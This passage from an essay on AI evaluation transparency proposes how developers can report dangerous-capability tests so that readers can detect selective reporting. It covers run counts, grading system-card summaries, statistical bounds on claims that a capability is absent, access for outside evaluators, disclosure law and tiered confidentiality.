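
- Did the developer run the evaluation on earlier versions of the model and not report it?
- Did the published results come from a version that differs from the released one?
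- What legal or strategic constraints limited publication, and how does the developer deal with the risk of unreported evaluations?
- Who received the results, and when?

The checklist also covers hashes of secret plans, but the database displays only information likely to appear in published documents and leaves planning decisions to preregistration services. A developer could therefore have a database entry without having answered every question on the checklist.

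Their audit of the database suggests that basic information is usually missing. Of the 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method it covered, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed to rerun the test. No entry linked to a preregistration. Most of the benchmarks don't test for dangerous capabilities, and much of the data comes from leaderboards and shared result files, which may omit details that exist elsewhere.

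The database had results from both developers and outsiders for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. For these pairs, developers supplied none of the basic settings, while outsiders supplied an average of 16.6% of them. Developers know the settings they used and could easily publish them.

### How to write the report

A developer that wants readers to be able to detect selection can work as follows:

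1. Before testing, list every planned test, its threshold and the results that would change the risk rating. Send the list to an outside body that will record the date.
2. Number each run when it starts, and record the model version, safeguards, prompts, tools and limits.
3. Keep the number if the run fails or someone stops it, and write down the reason.
4. For each test, publish the average score, the highest score, the uncertainty and the results under the strongest elicitation.
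5. Publish a count of all tests and runs, including those left out of the scores.
6. List every departure from the plan.

Pass marks should be set in the first step. *MERCI Cards (2026)*, a reporting framework for AI in high-stakes fields, calls for a separate pass mark on each aspect of performance before the scores arrive. The researchers admit they set none in their own trial. Their system averaged 0.92 but would have failed a pass mark of 0.80 on two aspects. A developer that saw those scores before setting pass marks could have chosen to judge the system on its average.

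*Rollout Cards (2026)*, a standard for research on AI agents, is a good model for the fifth step. For each number they report, researchers list the data that the calculation left out. Software can generate part of this list, and the researchers add omissions that it would miss, such as discarded timing information.

For the invented model Heron 3, the count might look like this:

| Item | Number |
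|---|---|
| Tests planned | 12 |
| Tests reported in full | 10 |
| Tests reported with details withheld for security | 1 |
| Tests abandoned because of a software fault | 1 |
| Runs started | 118 |
| Runs behind the reported scores | 100 |
| Runs on an earlier version of the model, left out | 12 |
| Interrupted runs, left out | 6 |

A reader would want to see the scores from the 12 runs on the earlier version. If those scores were higher than the published ones, later training might have made the model less dangerous, or the developer might have reported the more reassuring version. A reader who knows only the number of runs can't tell which happened, but does know to ask about it.

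Developers should keep adding to the list of departures after release. The system card for GPT-6 Astra has a dated change log. OpenAI (2026) noted there on 22 September that it had updated some of its alignment evaluations, and it put the results on the new versions in an appendix. The log lets readers see that the tests changed after the launch.

### Grading the summary of a system card

Many people read only the summary of a system card, so we should grade how much readers can check from the summary alone. Our example is the passage on chemical and biological risks in the summary of Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

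Anthropic uses two thresholds, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making new ones. It treated Mythos 5 as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, and called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It added that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

| Topic | Points | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | CB-2 has a description in words but no test score |
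| Model version | 0 | The passage names the model but not the versions tested |
| Safeguards | 0 | There is a judgement about the model without safeguards, but no account of which were on in the tests |
| Elicitation | 0 | No methods |
| Runs | 0 | No scores or intervals |
| Other conditions | 0 | No results from other setups |
| What would change the conclusion | 0 | No result that would have put the model above CB-2 |
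| Disagreement | 0.5 | Anthropic admits the doubt but doesn't explain it |

The passage scores 0.5 out of 8. This is not a grade for the whole card, because most of these details belong in the chapter on the tests, which a full grading would go through test by test. The grader should publish the quotation and reasoning behind each grade, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* does, so that others can dispute the grade.

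Still, Anthropic could have added a sentence to the summary saying what result would have put Mythos 5 above CB-2 and whether it had decided this before testing. Anthropic's admission of doubt is the most valuable part of the passage because readers can see from it that the decision was close. A more confident summary would have sounded more reassuring but would have scored 0.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes conditions of this kind for cyberattacks. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a goal. OpenAI judged that GPT-6 Astra had reached the threshold. These conditions are much more informative than a label, but readers can't tell how many systems count as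 "many". A developer could set the number in a registered plan.

Some conclusions depend on a comparison with an earlier model. In its July card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic judged that the model's chemical and biological risk did not exceed that of Mythos 5. McCaslin and colleagues warn that a rise in the absolute level of danger can go unnoticed over a series of such comparisons. If a 10% increase could go unnoticed in each comparison, the danger could nearly double over seven of them without anyone noticing. The doubt about Mythos 5 also applies to the judgement on Opus 5.

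Readers should check the age of the tests too. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination*, an outside assessment of the card for Claude Mythos 5.1, found that the newest automated test for CB-2 dated from a card Anthropic had published in May 2026. An older test can still be good, but it may have saturated.

### Judging a claim that a capability is absent

A developer may report that its model never succeeded at a dangerous task. How reassuring this is depends on the number of attempts. If the model's true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes in n independent attempts is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

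upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Attempts, all unsuccessful | Upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If all 60 attempts fail, the true success rate could still be about 5%. An attacker who made 20 attempts at that rate would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. A developer whose threshold for concern is a 1% success rate needs about 300 attempts without a success to claim that the model is below that threshold. A single success in 60 attempts would raise the upper limit on the true success rate from 4.9% to 7.7%.

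The attempts must also be independent. Suppose the 60 attempts were ten tries at each of six tasks, and the model always either succeeds or fails on a given task. The developer then has only six independent results, and the upper limit is 39%.

Selection weakens the claim further. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 4.6% chance of failing all of 60 attempts. If the developer runs five batches of 60 and reports only the one that best supports its case, the chance that at least one batch contains no successes rises to 21%. A reader can correct for this only if they know the number of batches. For five batches, the Bonferroni correction replaces 0.05 in the formula with 0.01, and the upper limit becomes 7.4%.

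For scores on a set of questions, as in the laboratory trial with novices, the whole interval must lie below the threshold.

An upper limit on a model's success rate accounts only for chance. It applies to the version, tools and prompts the developer used, and better elicitation could raise the success rate above it. A claim that a model lacks a capability is convincing if the developer fixed the threshold beforehand and the upper limit is still below it under the strongest elicitation a realistic attacker could manage. A developer that can't meet this standard can still make the weaker claim that it found no evidence of the capability.

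### What outside evaluators need

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, describe three levels of access.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's own tests |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Send prompts and read the answers | Brief statements, such as whether any results conflict |
| AL2 | Also fine-tune the model and see some of its internal signals | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals |
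| AL3 | See and change all of its internal workings | Full reports and transcripts |

More access to the model helps evaluators find capabilities that the developer missed. Even at AL1, the developer can supply a version without refusal training and switch off the classifiers.

But an evaluator who wants to detect selective reporting needs the developer's records more than access to the model. The evaluator could identify omitted runs from the full log without prompting the model. Complete access to the model would let them measure its abilities very well, but they still wouldn't know which runs the developer had left out. Under this scheme, full reports come only with AL3, but a developer could share its log much earlier because it reveals little about how the model works.

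A brief statement about internal results is a poor substitute for reporting them. OpenAI once confirmed that METR's findings did not contradict its own internal results. Such a statement is better than nothing, but the developer decides what counts as a contradiction.

Evaluators also need time. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues report that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a few days, evaluators can find obvious problems but can rarely build new tests or rerun failed ones, so a reassuring result from such a short test is weak evidence. With longer tests, the developer may change the model before release. Evaluators can reduce this problem by repeating a few tests on the final version.

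Evaluators' contracts with the developer usually determine whether they may publish their findings. If they need the developer's consent, outside reviews can also suffer from publication bias. A developer could hire four evaluators and let only the most favourable one publish. To prevent this, the developer should name every evaluator it hires and agree before testing that each may publish its own conclusions. The developer could still ask for redactions, provided the evaluator may state whether they affect the findings, as METR did in its study of four companies.

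Readers also need the evaluator's own words. In the June card, Anthropic described METR's testing as consistent with its conclusion about automated AI research, but a developer's one-line summary of an outside review is no more independent than the rest of its report. *EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas et al., 2025), a separate proposal from Evaluation Cards, recommends that developers link to each outside assessment and name the model version it covered. It also recommends a procedure for challenging a developer's claims, with a named team and deadlines for its replies.

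### What the law requires

Developers now have several legal duties to disclose test results, but none of the main rules clearly requires a complete list of the tests they ran.

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, and companies can sign the code of practice to show that they comply. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that describes their evaluations and results, but the public may see only a summary. Signatories must also give outside evaluators "appropriate" access. Charnock and colleagues find this term too vague for companies to know what to provide.

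California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments when they release a new model, including the results and the role of outside evaluators. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from using models internally. The duty to publish covers assessments made under the developer's own safety framework, so it may not apply to an exploratory test that the framework doesn't mention. But the law also bans materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and that ban might apply to a report that left out the most alarming results.

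New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, with agreed amendments that brought it close to California's law. The main difference for disclosure is that developers have only 72 hours to report a serious safety incident to the state.

The US federal framework of 2026 is voluntary and mainly concerns access to models. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), the executive order behind it called for government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release details of the framework, so the public can't tell whether developers must give the government their test results.

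A stronger rule would require developers to register every planned dangerous-capability test and later record what happened to it. Someone would also have to enforce the rule, since many sponsors of medical trials ignored a similar one.

### Keeping dangerous details secret

The main objection to full disclosure is that it could help attackers or competitors, and for some details this is clearly right. The prompts that drew the best answers from a model on a weapons test could help someone build a weapon, as could a working method for getting past the safeguards. Rivals could copy expensive software that a developer wrote for elicitation.

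The objection that disclosure helps attackers is much weaker for the information that exposes selection. An attacker learns almost nothing from knowing that a developer ran 12 tests and left 18 of 118 runs out of its scores. If a test's name would reveal something dangerous, the developer can publish a code number instead.

STREAM lets developers leave out sensitive details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government safety institute, and print that party's statement in the report. One of its sample questions omits the name of a virus and all the laboratory steps, but readers still learn that the missing steps ran to about 600 words and that the question was of typical difficulty.

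A developer can divide its report into three tiers:

| Tier | Contents | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Public report | Thresholds, versions, scores, number of tests and runs, and a list of redactions | Everyone |
| Confidential register | Every plan, run and score, with reasons for leaving any out | A regulator or safety institute |
| Restricted material | Dangerous questions and answers, and ways past the safeguards | A few specialists |

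Other industries already protect the kind of material that belongs in the restricted tier. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and records of who opened each file. California's law has a simpler version of tiered disclosure. A developer that redacts its published documents must describe the kind of information it removed, give its reasons and keep the full text for five years.

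A confidential register is useful to readers only if the reviewer's public statement about it is specific. Readers learn very little from "We reviewed the company's process." From "We saw all 118 runs, and none of the 18 omitted would have changed the risk rating," they learn whether the omissions matter, which they can't tell from the public report. The developer should also choose the reviewer before testing begins, so that it can't look for a more lenient one after a bad result.

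Commercial secrecy justifies only a delay in publication, as with a leaderboard's submission log. The register could keep the scores of unreleased versions private until the model goes on sale.

Under this arrangement, the public would have to trust the institute that keeps the register. The institute could make mistakes, lack staff or give in to political pressure, but unlike the developer, it would have no product that a low score would help it sell.
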